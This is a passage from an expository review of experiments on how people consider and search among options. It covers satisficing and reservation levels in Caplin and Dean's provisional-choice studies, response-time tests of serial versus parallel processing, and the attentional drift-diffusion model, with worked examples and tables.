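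Even these limits depend on people considering the travel modes in order from A to D. Researchers can check this because the experiment recorded the order in which people opened information.

The prices and travel times of the four modes also changed between choices. The data contain 93 combinations of these prices and times, and none appeared with more than one menu. If people chose D less often after C joined the menu, the reason might be that D was also more expensive. Cattaneo and colleagues assume that such differences were unrelated to which modes were on the menu. Repeating the same prices and times across menus would remove the need for this assumption.

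### Checking attention rules directly

Researchers who observe which options people consider can test an attention rule without knowing anyone's preferences, by counting how often people consider each set of options. Suppose a menu lists soup, curry and salad, and a diner considers only curry on half of days and only salad on the other half. When salad sells out, she considers both soup and curry every day. This violates monotonic attention, because her chance of considering only curry falls from 50% to zero, but it doesn't violate attention overload, because she considers each remaining dish more often than before.

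Ellis, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay's *Consistency and Heterogeneity in Consideration and Choice* (2025) and Khan, Krajbich and colleagues' *Measuring Consideration* (2026) report experiments that observe consideration directly. According to Cattaneo and colleagues, this research finds that people often consider only some of their options, and that the options they consider vary. Cattaneo and colleagues also describe monotonicity as one of the more demanding conditions. One possible reason, illustrated by the diner example, is that people who look more carefully at a short menu than a long one can easily violate it.

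Attention can also spread from one option to another. A shopper who notices one product may then notice others that share its features or appear in the same advertisement. Chadd (2023), in *Random network consideration*, tested a model of these spillovers in the laboratory and found many violations of its predictions about attention. The deterministic model assumed that a person always considers the same options from the same menu, so some of the violations could reflect random variation in attention, even if attention does spread between related products.

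### The gap between inspecting and considering

In the list model, people take the default only if they have considered nothing. In the travel experiment, people took the default in about 60 of the 1,809 choices that included a travel mode, and in a few of those cases they had first opened information about a travel mode. Those few choices contradict the model if opening information about an option counts as considering it.

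These people may have opened a price and then forgotten it, rejected the travel mode at a glance because it cost too much, or pressed the wrong button. Some may have wanted the default, since two participants ranked it above at least one travel mode. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right.

Cattaneo and colleagues respond by treating what people open as a record of search, separate from the consideration set from which they choose. This is reasonable, but it means the inspection records can't refute the model. If a person can inspect an option without considering it, a record of what she opened can't show that she considered something before taking the default.

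People often chose options they had not inspected. On menus with all four travel modes, they opened nothing in 54% of choices but took the default in only 4%, so in about half of choices they must have picked a travel mode without opening anything. They already knew how the modes ranked on price and speed, so someone who wanted the fastest mode, A, could choose it immediately. With only one travel mode on the menu, they had even less reason to look, because they could tell that the default was worse.

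Eye tracking has similar problems. Reutskaja and colleagues counted any look of at least 50 milliseconds, which may be too short for someone to weigh up a snack. Their models assume that students have to look directly at a snack to learn its value, but a student might recognise a familiar wrapper out of the corner of her eye. Students also had to look at a snack while pressing the key to choose it, so the chosen snack always counted as inspected.

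Researchers can also ask people which options they considered. *Seen but not considered?*, by Edenbrandt, Lagerkvist and colleagues, compares such answers with eye-tracking measures. People's answers can include options they knew without looking, but people may forget options they rejected quickly, or name ones they think they should have considered.

Hiding information can also change the process an experimenter wants to observe. Uncovering a price takes more effort than glancing at a visible one, so people may rely more on what they already know. If they can open only one fact at a time, they have to remember the first price to compare it with the second. De Lara and Dean's button made everyone uncover prizes in sequence, so their experiment shows when people stop such a search, but not whether they would search that way if all the prizes were visible. An experimenter could measure this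 effect by randomly assigning some people to see the same menus in full.

A better test of consideration is whether the information people open affects their choices. An experimenter could randomly vary the price behind a travel mode's button while keeping everything people see before opening it the same. If people who open a low price choose that mode more often than people who open a high one, at least some of them are taking the price into account. If the price makes no difference, they may be opening it without using it, or they may like or dislike the mode too strongly for the price to matter. Using a wider range of prices would help separate these explanations.

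## Provisional choices recorded during a decision

Experimenters can record which option a person would take at each moment before her final choice. Each switch reveals a preference between two options she knew about, whereas a record of what she inspected shows only where she looked. Caplin and Dean call a sequence of these provisional choices "choice process data". With Daniel Martin, they collected such data from 76 New York University students, who faced 1,066 menus of dollar prizes written out as sums.

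### Payment for a random moment

The menus were of the same six types as in the team's experiment on final choices, with 10, 20 or 40 sums of three or seven operations each. Prizes averaged about $4 and couldn't exceed $35, and the instructions included a graph of how likely each amount was. Each round began with a $0 prize selected, which was worse than any other. Students then had up to two minutes to click on prizes, and could change their selection as often as they liked. The computer drew a random moment from those two minutes, and the prize selected at that moment became the student's choice for the round. A student who finished early could press a submit button, and her last selection counted for the remaining time. A typical session had 40 rounds, two of which counted for payment.

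This rule rewards students for always selecting the best prize they have found so far. Suppose a student has selected a $6 prize and, after 20 seconds, works out that another sum comes to $14. If she waits ten seconds before clicking on it and the random moment falls in that gap, she gets $6 instead of $14. The researchers made early moments more likely, and if their distribution spans the full two minutes, the moment has about a 20% chance of falling in the gap. Waiting would therefore cost her an average of $1.60 in a round that counted, or about 8 cents per round, since only two of the 40 rounds counted. The incentive is small, but clicking takes almost no effort and she gains nothing by waiting. In a survey afterwards, 58 of the 76 students said directly that they had always kept their favourite selected.

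A student's first click may be less informative, because any prize is better than $0. She might click on a sum she hasn't read and later switch to one she knows is worth $7. If the unread sum was worth $12, she will seem to have switched to something she likes less, although she acted sensibly. This would make students look less like sequential searchers than they are.

### Two tests

Someone who searches sequentially keeps the best prize found so far, so each new selection should be worth at least as much as the last. Conversely, if a student's selections never fall in value, sequential search can explain them, because she may have looked only at the prizes she selected.

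A satisficer should also keep searching while her selected prize is below her reservation level, and stop as soon as it reaches that level. The table shows both tests for a student with a reservation level of $12 and a menu whose best prize is $17.

| Selections after the opening $0 | Do they rise in value? | Do they fit a reservation level of $12? |
|---|---|---|
| $6, $9, $14, then submits | Yes | Yes |
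| $9, $6, $14, then submits | No, she gives up $9 for $6 | Yes |
| $6, $14, $17, then submits | Yes | No, she continues after finding $14 |
| $6, $9, then submits | Yes | No, she stops at $9 |

The student in the top row passes both tests even though she misses the best prize. An experimenter who doesn't know her reservation level can compare several rounds. If she continued past $6 and $9 and stopped at $14, any level above $9 and up to $14 fits. If she continued past $15 in another round, no single level fits both rounds.

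Caplin and Dean also derived tests for ordinary goods, whose values the experimenter doesn't know. A diner who switches from soup to curry reveals that she prefers curry, and sequential search fails if such preferences form a cycle. Satisficing allows further conclusions about dishes she never selected:

1. Offered soup and curry, she selects soup and then switches to curry. She kept searching after finding soup, so soup is below her reservation level.
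2. Offered soup and salad, she selects only soup. Soup isn't good enough to stop her search, so she must have looked at the salad and liked it less. Salad is therefore also below her reservation level.
3. Offered curry and salad, she ends up with salad. Salad isn't good enough to stop her search either, so she must have looked at the curry and liked it less.

She then prefers curry to soup, soup to salad and salad to curry. A satisficer with a fixed preference could not make these choices, even though no two of her switches contradict each other.

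### Mostly upward switches

After moving away from $0, students switched at least once more in 67% of rounds, and made 1.4 such switches on average. The table shows how often they missed the best prize, excluding the 94 rounds in which time ran out before they pressed submit. For comparison, it includes the 22 students who chose from the same prizes with no time limit and ordinary payment, where only the final selection counted.

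| Prizes on the menu | Operations per sum | Missed the best prize, random-moment payment | Missed the best prize, ordinary payment | Average loss, random-moment payment | Average loss, ordinary payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11% | 7% | $0.42 | $0.41 |
| 20 | 3 | 26% | 22% | $1.62 | $1.10 |
| 40 | 3 | 38% | 29% | $2.26 | $2.30 |
| 10 | 7 | 47% | 24% | $3.69 | $1.69 |
| 20 | 7 | 59% | 56% | $4.51 | $4.00 |
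| 40 | 7 | 81% | 65% | $8.30 | $7.12 |

Caplin and colleagues measured how closely each student's selections met the first test by finding the largest share that could be kept without the value ever falling. For the sequence $6, $9, $7, $14, removing either the $9 or the $7 leaves a rising sequence, so the score is 75%. Almost 70% of students scored above 90%. The researchers classed 68 of the 76 students as sequential searchers because each scored higher than 95% of simulated students who switched just as often but at random.

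The exact number depends on the method. Caplin and Dean (2010), in *Enhanced Choice Experiments*, used a looser cut-off and counted 72. A measure based on the dollars students lost by switching to worse options gives 62, because some of those switches were expensive.

With short sums, between 94% and 97% of selections fitted a rising sequence, and menu size made little difference. With long sums, between 82% and 86% did. On menus of 40 long sums, students missed the best prize four times out of five, yet most of their switches were to a better one. This is good evidence that they had a fixed preference for more money but hadn't found the best prize.

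Rising selections don't show that a student stopped early, since someone who worked through every sum one at a time would produce them too. They also don't fully rule out simultaneous evaluation, because a person who forms a rough impression of every option at once and gradually refines it should also switch to better options more often than to worse ones. That is hard to imagine with 40 sums written in words, but easier with familiar snacks.

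### Estimating where students stopped

To estimate reservation levels, Caplin and colleagues classified selections as decisions to stop or continue searching. A selection counted as continuing if the student later switched to another prize, and as stopping if she pressed submit without switching again and the prize was not the best on the menu. If her last selection was the best prize, the researchers counted it as neither, because she may have kept searching without finding a reason to switch.

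They assumed that everyone facing the same kind of menu had the same reservation level v̄, but that it varied slightly from one decision to the next. The probability of stopping with a prize worth v is then

P(stop) = Φ(v − v̄),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1. If v̄ is $10, a student holding $9 stops 16% of the time, and one holding $12 stops 98% of the time. The researchers chose the value of v̄ that made the observed decisions most likely, using only the 68 sequential searchers.

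| Prizes on the menu | Operations per sum | Estimated reservation level | Decisions that fit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $9.54 | 90% |
| 20 | 3 | $11.18 | 87% |
| 40 | 3 | $15.54 | 82% |
| 10 | 7 | $6.36 | 81% |
| 20 | 7 | $9.95 | 78% |
| 40 | 7 | $10.84 | 78% |

Six of the 68 students followed the estimated levels less than half the time. Leaving them out raised the estimates by less than $1.

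Caplin and colleagues compare the fit with the 50% expected if people stopped or continued at random. That benchmark is easy to beat because roughly three-quarters of the decisions were to continue. Students made about 1.4 switches per round, each of which counts as a decision to continue, while only the 44% or so of rounds that ended without the best prize count as decisions to stop. Always predicting that students would continue would therefore be right about three-quarters of the time, and the reservation levels do only slightly better.

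Response times also support satisficing. Students whose first selection was valuable stopped quickly, and those who switched most often took much longer. If students had searched for a fixed time and then taken the best prize they had found, they would have stopped at about the same time whatever they found.

### The order of search

Students' later selections tended to be further down the screen. A test like the one for rising values classified 53% of them as searching from top to bottom. The further down the best prize was, the less likely these students were to find it. Among the others, its position had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant.

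In a separate experiment, 21 students chose from 206 menus of 20 sums, and each sum had one to nine operations. Eight students tended to search both from top to bottom and from short sums to long ones, six only from top to bottom, and three only from short to long. Caplin and Dean report that students who worked downwards were more likely than those who started with short sums to find a long, valuable sum near the top, and less likely to find a short, valuable one at the bottom.

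Search order also gives some information about prizes that students never selected. If a student works strictly downwards and selects the tenth prize, she should already have examined the nine above it, and none of them should be worth more. The selections of students who searched from top to bottom fitted this prediction about 92% of the time with short sums, but only about 58% of the time with long sums. The researchers suggest that students skipped some of the long sums, but students may also have miscalculated them.

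### Full search with calculation errors

Students might examine every sum and still miss the best prize because they make mistakes. To test this explanation, Caplin and colleagues built a model in which a student sees each prize's true value plus a random error, then takes the prize that looks best. They estimated the size of the errors from final choices, separately for each type of menu. For example, if a student picks $10 from a menu of $7, $10 and $12, the errors must be large enough to make $10 look better than $12, but not so large that $7 would probably look better still.

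| Prizes on the menu | Operations per sum | Typical error (standard deviation) | Actually missed the best prize | Missed it in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | $1.91 | 11% | 8% |
| 20 | 3 | $2.85 | 26% | 20% |
| 40 | 3 | $3.54 | 38% | 25% |
| 10 | 7 | $5.32 | 47% | 32% |
| 20 | 7 | $5.23 | 59% | 38% |
| 40 | 7 | $7.25 | 81% | 44% |

The researchers reject the model for three reasons. The errors seem too large, because a typical error of $3.54 on a short sum is almost as much as the average prize. Even with errors of this size, the model predicts too few missed prizes, and on menus of 40 long sums it predicts an average loss of $2.48, when the actual average was $8.30. Errors this large should also have made students switch to worse prizes more often than they did.

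This is strong evidence against full search with errors of this kind. But the model assumes that every sum is slightly or moderately wrong, whereas someone adding up words may get most sums right and occasionally overlook a "minus nine". Rare, large errors might explain more of the missed prizes without predicting so many bad switches. They would also fit the finding that some downward switches led to large losses.

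Students may also have miscalculated some of the sums they did read. Suppose a student selects a $14 prize, reads the rest of the menu and misjudges a $17 prize as $11. She then submits, and the researchers record that she stopped searching at $14. The estimated reservation levels therefore partly reflect calculation errors, probably more so with long sums.

The later experiment by de Lara and Dean, in which people had to uncover prizes one at a time, helps to separate unfinished search from mistakes about prizes already uncovered. On menus of 11, 16 or 21 options that included something better than the default, people stopped before uncovering a better prize 10% to 19% of the time. They kept the default after uncovering a better prize about 20% of the time, because they either misjudged its value or hadn't worked it out. Unfinished search can therefore explain many poor choices, but mistakes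 about prizes people had uncovered may be just as common.

### How the payment rule changes search

Paying for a random moment gives students a reason to stop sooner. A prize found late in the round is less likely to count, so searching for it is worth less. Let J(t) be the chance that the random moment is still to come at time t. If working out another sum costs k, the best reservation level u*(t) satisfies

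k = J(t) × ∫ (u − u*(t)) f(u) du, taken over all values u above u*(t).

The reservation level stays the same with ordinary payment, where J(t) is always 1, but it should fall during the round with random-moment payment. Suppose the effort of working out one more sum is equivalent to losing 20 cents. For the prizes in this experiment, the best reservation level then starts at about $12. After 30 seconds, there is about a 53% chance that the random moment is still to come, and the level should have fallen to about $9.50. After a minute, the chance is 11% and the level should be about $3.

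To test whether students' reservation levels fell during a round, Caplin and colleagues compared pairs of decisions. If a student continued past $11 after 20 seconds in one round but stopped at $9 after a minute in another, her reservation level may have fallen. If she instead stopped at $9 after 20 seconds and continued past $11 after a minute, a falling level can't explain it. Students' choices contradicted the fixed rule in 24% of the comparisons it makes predictions about, and the falling rule in 32%. If students had lowered their reservation levels during the round, their choices should have contradicted the falling rule less often than the fixed one.

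This result also counts against a version of Simon's theory described in *Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), in which a searcher sets a high threshold and lowers it if nothing meets it within a certain time. Caplin and colleagues suggest instead that students followed a rule of thumb that works reasonably well in many situations, without adjusting it to the payment rule.

The students paid for a random moment missed the best prize 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.7% for those with ordinary payment, giving each type of menu equal weight. Some of this difference came from the time limit, since another 29 students with ordinary payment and a two-minute limit missed the best prize 39.5% of the time. The remaining gap of about 4 percentage points may come from the weaker incentive to search, or from differences between the groups. Estimated reservation levels were lower with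 random-moment payment on four of the six types of menu, as the theory predicts, but higher on the other two.

Students paid only for their final choice could also click on prizes beforehand, and many did, although it earned them nothing. They switched to a less valuable prize in only 8% of rounds, compared with 10% when students were paid for their selection at a random moment. The payment rule may have changed how long students searched, but it doesn't seem to be why they usually switched to more valuable prizes.

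### Why reservation levels rise with menu size

Reservation levels were lower for long sums than for short ones, as the optimal-search model predicts if long sums take more effort. But they also rose with the size of the menu, which the model doesn't predict, because the next sum takes the same effort and has the same chance of being valuable whether 5 or 35 others remain. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, marks the complexity effect as predicted by theory and the menu-size effect as not predicted.

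Leaving aside the random-moment payment, a reservation level of $9.54 on menus of 10 is optimal if reading another short sum takes effort worth about 37 cents, while $15.54 on menus of 40 is optimal if it takes effort worth about 8 cents. For both levels to be optimal, reading the same kind of sum would have to take more than four times as much effort on a menu of 10 as on a menu of 40.

Caplin and colleagues suggest that students may have responded to menu size out of habit, because in everyday life looking at more options helps people learn what is available. De Lara and Dean's theory supports part of this idea. In the theory, someone who doesn't know how good a menu is may set a higher reservation level when more options remain, because what she learns can guide more of her later search. In their experiment, people who could learn about the menu from the prizes they saw were less likely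 to stop when more prizes remained. The number remaining made no clear difference to people who had been told that the prizes they had seen would not help them predict the rest. The students in the earlier experiment also knew the distribution of prizes, so they had no good reason to respond to menu size.

The increase could also come partly from fitting one reservation level to many people. Suppose half the students accept any prize worth at least $6 and the other half hold out for at least $18. Among students holding a prize between those values, half will stop and half will continue, so the estimate will be close to the average value of the prizes they hold. Larger menus contain more valuable prizes, so the estimate will rise even if no student changes her reservation level. Estimating a separate level for each student and menu size would show whether this happened.

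Defaults may affect reservation levels too. In *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay (2025) asked people to choose from ten strings of symbols, each worth 10 cents for every # it contained. Some people first saw a default of $1.40, and a random draw then decided whether they received it or had to choose a string. Those who had to choose picked more valuable strings than people who had never seen a default, even though they could no longer have the default and it should not have affected their search. Chadd and colleagues explain this with a model in which ending up below the default feels like a loss, which raises the reservation level. Seeing the default might also have made people count the symbols more carefully.

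### Provisional choices with ordinary goods

Provisional choices could help show whether a new layout changes a person's search or her preferences. Caplin and Dean prove that if the layout affects only search order and the reservation level, her switches under every layout must fit a single ranking. Suppose a diner switches from soup to curry with one menu card, but from curry to soup with another. A different search order can't explain this, because she knew about both dishes each time. She must have changed her mind about them or made a mistake. If her switches fit one ranking, an experimenter can learn her preferences from a layout that is easy to search and use them to interpret her choices from a harder one.

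The theory also predicts that preselecting an option either guarantees that a satisficer chooses it or makes no difference, provided she always examines the preselected option first. She keeps it whenever it reaches her reservation level. If it doesn't, she chooses it only when it is the best option on the menu, in which case she would have chosen it anyway. A general tendency to favour preselected options, even unsatisfactory ones, would contradict this prediction.

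These tests suit options that people evaluate one at a time. Caplin and Dean used sums in their first experiment partly because sums favoured the theory, and they expect the theory to do worse when people can easily compare options feature by feature. Someone choosing an apartment might provisionally select the largest, switch to a better-located one and then switch back after comparing prices. Her choices would fail the test for sequential search even if her preferences never changed.

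## Response-time tests of one-at-a-time and side-by-side evaluation

A person whose provisional choices keep rising in value may be examining options one at a time, or she may be weighing several at once and gradually sharpening her impressions. Psychologists call the first process serial and the second parallel. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, defines serial processing as finishing one item before starting the next. In parallel processing, work on all the items goes on at the same time, although some may finish before others. Researchers have mostly tried to distinguish the two by timing people's responses.

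### Why larger menus take longer either way

In the lottery experiment by Aguiar and colleagues, people took longer to choose from larger menus. This is consistent with reading the lotteries one by one, but doesn't establish that they did so. In 1966, the psychologist Saul Sternberg concluded from a similar pattern that people search memory one item at a time. When people in his experiments searched a short memorised list for an item, their response times rose in almost a straight line as the list grew.

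Parallel processing can also take longer when there are more items. Suppose evaluating an option takes either 2 or 4 seconds, with equal probability, and a person can evaluate any number of options at once without slowing down. One option takes her 3 seconds on average. If there are more, she has to wait for the slowest, which takes 3.5 seconds on average for two options and almost 3.9 for four. The increase levels off, so Sternberg's straight line was good evidence against this kind of parallel processing.

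Response times that rise with the number of options can also come from parallel processing with limited capacity, in which each option progresses more slowly when there are more of them. Suppose a person can evaluate one option in 3 seconds at full capacity. If she divides that capacity equally among four options, she finishes them all after 12 seconds. Someone who spends 3 seconds on each in turn also takes 12 seconds. Several researchers, including Townsend, pointed out this problem around 1970. Townsend therefore treats rising response times as evidence of limited capacity, which may or may not come from serial processing. Flat response times are more informative, because someone who evaluates every option one at a time should take longer when there are more.

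A serial model, in which options are evaluated one at a time, can be mathematically identical to a parallel model, in which they are evaluated side by side. *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics* (2018) gives the example of a serial model from 1963 and a parallel model with exponential processing times. With exponential times, an unfinished evaluation is equally likely to finish in the next second however long it has already taken. If a person evaluates three options side by side in this way and each takes an average of 6 seconds, the first evaluation finishes after an average of 2 seconds, the next 3 seconds later, and the last 6 seconds after that. A serial process whose three evaluations average 2, 3 and 6 seconds, also with exponential times, produces the same pattern, so no amount of data on finishing times could tell the two apart. Townsend, Yang and Burns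 (2011), in *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, call serial and parallel models "shockingly hard to tell apart".

Researchers learn more when extra items make people faster. Suppose a diner will take any acceptable dish, and every dish on the menu is acceptable. If she evaluates the dishes one at a time from the top, she stops at the first, so a longer menu shouldn't change her response time. If she evaluates them in parallel, she can take whichever dish she finishes evaluating first. If each evaluation is equally likely to take 2 or 4 seconds, independently of the others, her average time falls from 3 seconds with one dish to 2.5 with two.

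White and colleagues (2026) used this approach, the redundant-targets method, with written words. A second target helped people judging the words' colour, which rules out the standard serial model for that task. It hurt people judging the words' meaning, which fits either the standard serial model or some parallel models with limited capacity.

*Contrasting holistic-compensatory with probabilistic heuristic strategies in multi-attribute decisions* describes research by Glöckner and Betsch in which people decided faster after the experimenters added an attribute that made the information more coherent. This finding counts against a process that reads every attribute in turn. It is weaker evidence against a serial process that can stop early, because the new attribute might settle the decision before the person reads the rest.

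### Making each component fast or slow

In 1995, Townsend and Nozawa set out a method that doesn't depend on the number of items. It applies to tasks with two components, such as two features of an object or two options on a menu. The experimenter varies whether each component is present and whether it is fast or slow to process, so the method is called the double factorial design. The experimenter measures capacity by comparing trials with both components to trials with only one, and distinguishes serial from parallel processing using the four conditions in which both components are present.

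Let L stand for slow and H for fast, with component A first. LH is then the average response time when A is slow and B is fast. The mean interaction contrast is

MIC = (LL − LH) − (HL − HH).

The first bracket is the time that slowing B adds when A is slow, and the second is the time it adds when A is fast. The contrast is the difference between them. The table gives an example in which a fast component takes 200 milliseconds and a slow one takes 300.

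| Process | LL | LH | HL | HH | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, completes both | 600 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 0 |
| Serial, completes only A | 300 | 300 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Parallel, waits for both | 300 | 300 | 300 | 200 | −100 |
| Parallel, stops at the first to finish | 300 | 200 | 200 | 200 | +100 |
| Pooled | 150 | 120 | 120 | 100 | +10 |

If a person completes two components one after the other, each delay adds 100 milliseconds to her response time, whether or not the other component is also delayed. If she works on them in parallel and must finish both, a second delay adds no time because it overlaps with the first. If she can stop as soon as either component is finished, she takes longer only when both are slow.

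The last row is for a "coactive" process, which adds evidence from both components into a single total. A fast component alone would bring the total to the level needed for a response in 200 milliseconds, and a slow one would take 300, so two fast ones together take 100.

People also need time to press a key. If that adds 400 milliseconds to every response, it cancels out of the contrast.

### Comparing whole distributions

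Two of the processes in the table have a contrast of zero and two have a positive one. To separate them, researchers compare entire distributions of response times. Let S(t) be the probability that a person has not yet responded at time t. The survivor interaction contrast is

SIC(t) = [S_LL(t) − S_LH(t)] − [S_HL(t) − S_HH(t)].

In the serial process that completes both components, only the HH response has arrived by 450 milliseconds, so the contrast is (1 − 1) − (1 − 0) = −1. By 550 milliseconds, only the LL response has yet to arrive, so the contrast is +1.

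| Process | Contrast in the example | Typical shape when times vary |
|---|---|---|
| Serial, completes both | −1 from 400 to 500 ms, +1 from 500 to 600 | Negative, then positive by the same amount |
| Serial, completes only one | 0 throughout | Flat at zero |
| Parallel, waits for both | −1 from 200 to 300 ms | Never positive |
| Parallel, stops at the first to finish | +1 from 200 to 300 ms | Never negative |
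| Pooled | −1 from 100 to 120 ms, +1 from 120 to 150 | Briefly negative, then positive by more |

The area under each curve, counting area below zero as negative, equals the mean contrast. For the pooled process, this is −20 + 30, or +10.

### When slowing one component affects the other

These predictions require that each manipulation changes the processing time of its own component and nothing else, a condition called selective influence. Limited capacity can violate it. Suppose a person works on both components at once, with half her capacity on each, and gives her full capacity to the remaining one when the other is finished. Two fast components then take 400 milliseconds and two slow ones take 600. If one is fast and the other slow, she finishes the fast one after 400 milliseconds. By then the slow one is two-thirds done, and she completes the rest at full capacity in another 100.

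Her response times are therefore 600, 500, 500 and 400 milliseconds, the same as in the serial process. Selective influence fails because a slow A finishes after 600 milliseconds when B is slow but after 500 when B is fast. If she kept half her capacity on each component throughout, the times would be 600, 600, 600 and 400. The contrast would then be −200, and the experimenter would correctly conclude that she worked in parallel. The design therefore still works when capacity is limited, but not when capacity moves from one component to the other.

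Townsend and Liu (2022), in *Varieties of Selective Influence*, call the assumption of selective influence critical and "testable to some extent". One check is whether, at every moment, people are most likely to have responded in the HH condition and least likely in LL. Failing this check would be evidence against the assumption. But the person who moves her capacity passes, so passing doesn't establish selective influence.

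### Faces, bugs and hotels

The best evidence from this method comes from perception and categorisation, where answers are right or wrong. In *Second-order facial features are processed analytically in composite faces*, Cheng and Little (2025) had people sort drawings of faces by the distance between the eyes and the height of the lips. A face belonged to the target category only if it met the rule for both features, so people had to check both. The researchers made a feature slow to judge by setting its value close to the category boundary.

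The best-fitting model was a mixture in which people processed the two halves of the face serially on some trials and in parallel on others. Splitting the face increased the proportion of serial trials. There was no strong evidence that people pooled the two halves, although psychologists often assume that people see a face as a single whole.

A mixture of serial and parallel trials can look purely parallel. If half the trials in the timing example were serial and half were parallel with both components completed, the four averages would be 450, 400, 400 and 300 milliseconds. The mean contrast would be −50 milliseconds, and a researcher who looked only at its sign would conclude that processing was always parallel. Cheng and Little identified the mixture by fitting models to the data.

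Fifić and Rieskamp (2012), in *The Rosetta stone for cognitive and decision strategies*, applied the design to a task closer to choice. Forty participants learned to judge which of two bugs scored higher on some criterion, using three cues. In one environment the cues were right about equally often (71%, 70% and 68% of the time), so combining them helped. In the other they were right 80%, 59% and 53% of the time, so someone who used only the best cue would lose little. The researchers then made two of the cues fast or slow to process.

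| Pattern of response times | Similar cues | One much better cue |
|---|---|---|
| Used both cues | 80% | 33% |
| Stopped early | 0% | 50% |
| Serial | 60% | 83% |
| Parallel | 20% | 0% |

The first two rows classify people by when they stopped and the last two by the order of processing. The remaining people fit none of the patterns. People seem to have adapted how much they read to what they had learned, and most read the cues one at a time. But the percentages may be based on few people. Those in one environment are all multiples of one-fifth and those in the other are all multiples of one-sixth, which is unlikely if each group had about 20 members.

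Another approach suggests that parallel processing is more common. *Intuitive and deliberate decisions* (2026) classified people by their choices, decision times and confidence, without making individual cues faster or slower. A parallel model best fitted 50–60% of participants, while a model that adds up weighted cues best fitted fewer than 30%. The tasks differed, so both results could be right. But this kind of comparison finds only the best of the models tested, and a different serial model might have done better.

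Cooper and Hawkins (2021), in *Discriminating between decision strategies in preferential choice*, set out to extend the factorial approach to preferences from questions with correct answers. A 2022 talk, *Discriminating between models of processing in multi-attribute choice*, describes an experiment in which people accepted or rejected hotels based on price and rating. The experimenters told them how to combine the two attributes, for example by accepting a hotel only if both were good. A statistical model then identified the expected process from the data.

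In a 2026 paper in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, Cooper and Hawkins report that their model identified the expected strategy for every participant in an experiment that manipulated which strategy people should use. This is good evidence that response times and choices together can reveal a strategy when people follow one. It doesn't show which strategy they would use when booking their own hotels. The model classifies people by whether they process all the attributes and whether good attributes can make up for bad ones, so the result also doesn't show whether people read the attributes one at a time.

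### What a test of preference would need

To apply the factorial method to preferences, an experimenter has to change how fast people process an attribute without changing how much they like it. Cheng and Little's technique would not work because raising a hotel's price closer to the most a person would pay should slow her down, but it also makes the hotel a worse deal.

Writing the price as a sum slows people down without changing the price, but it may still change their choices, as longer sums did in the lottery experiment. *Attribute latencies causally shape intertemporal decisions* gives another reason for concern. Among 126 people choosing between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, a measure of the timing of the two attributes in half of the trials correlated at 0.90 with how often people chose the later payment in the other half. If slowing down one attribute lets the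 other influence the decision first, the four conditions will differ in preference as well as speed.

Two money prizes would make a cleaner test. An experimenter could offer $14 and $9, write each as a short or long sum, and randomise which appears first. Someone who works out both sums in turn should have a mean contrast of zero, whereas someone who works on both at once and waits for both answers should have a negative contrast. The length of the second sum shouldn't affect a satisficer who accepts the $14 when it comes first. The experimenter would need to check that people choose the $14 equally often in all four conditions, because if long sums cause many mistakes, leaving out the wrong answers could distort the contrast.

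People almost certainly do sums one at a time, so this experiment would be a better test of the method than of how people choose. Choices between snacks would be more interesting. Blurring a snack's photograph might slow recognition, but it might also make the snack look less appetising, so people would need to rate the blurred and clear versions separately.

The experiment would also need enough trials to distinguish a small contrast from zero. If a person's response times in each condition have a standard deviation of one second, 100 trials per condition give the contrast a standard error of 200 milliseconds, twice the size of the effect in the timing example. Reducing the error to 50 milliseconds would take 1,600 trials per condition, or 6,400 snack choices. Combining many people's data would also reduce the error, but a group of serial and parallel evaluators would look like the mixture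 in the face experiment. Longer delays would work better. If a long sum adds 2 seconds, parallel processing that waits for both answers gives a contrast of about −2 seconds, which would be easy to detect with 100 trials per condition.

Even a clear result might apply to only one stage of the decision. *Multiple decisions about one object involve parallel sensory acquisition* (2021) reports that people making two visual judgements took in the information in parallel but used it serially. A shopper might likewise see two prices at once but evaluate them one at a time.

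Townsend describes another test, which limits viewing time and leaves the speed of each component unchanged. An experimenter could show four snacks together for 4 seconds, or one after another for a second each. A serial evaluator has about a second for each snack in both formats, so she should choose equally well. A parallel evaluator with unlimited capacity gets 4 seconds for each snack in the first format but only one in the second, so she should choose worse when the snacks appear one at a time. Perception experiments of this kind have favoured parallel processing.

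If people choose worse snacks from the separate displays, the cause could also be forgetting or the difficulty of comparing snacks. Similar problems may explain why students in Schneider and colleagues' study chose worse when they rated lotteries one by one. Equally good choices would also be ambiguous, because someone who evaluates four snacks in parallel, dividing a fixed capacity among them, gives each the equivalent of one second of full attention.

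## Experiments that lengthen or redirect looking

If an option counts for more while people are looking at it, an experimenter should be able to change their choices by changing where they look. To test this, experimenters control how long people see each option or draw their eyes to one side, then record what they choose.

### The attentional drift-diffusion model

Krajbich, Armel and Rangel (2010), in *Visual fixations and the computation and comparison of value in simple choice*, turned this idea into a model. A running total V measures how far the evidence favours the left option over the right. It starts at 0, and the person chooses the left option if V reaches +1 and the right option if it reaches −1. Let L and R be the values of the two options. While she looks at the left option, V changes every millisecond according to

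V(t) = V(t − 1) + d(L − θR) + noise,

and while she looks at the right option,

V(t) = V(t − 1) + d(θL − R) + noise.

The constant d sets how fast evidence builds up. The discount θ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that an option keeps while she isn't looking at it. Where she looks makes no difference if θ is 1, while an option's value has no effect when she isn't looking at it if θ is 0.

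Suppose a student rates the crisps on the left 4 and the chocolate on the right 5. With Krajbich and colleagues' estimates for the group (θ = 0.3 and d = 0.0002), V rises by an average of 0.2 × (4 − 1.5), or 0.5, for each second she looks at the crisps. It falls by an average of 0.2 × (5 − 1.2), or 0.76, for each second she looks at the chocolate. The table shows what happens as she looks at the crisps for longer, assuming she switches often enough for the two rates to average out.

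| Share of time spent on the crisps | Average change in V per second | Chance of choosing the crisps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.13 | 34% |
| 60% | 0.00 | 50% |
| 70% | +0.12 | 65% |

If θ were 1, she would choose the crisps 27% of the time wherever she looked.

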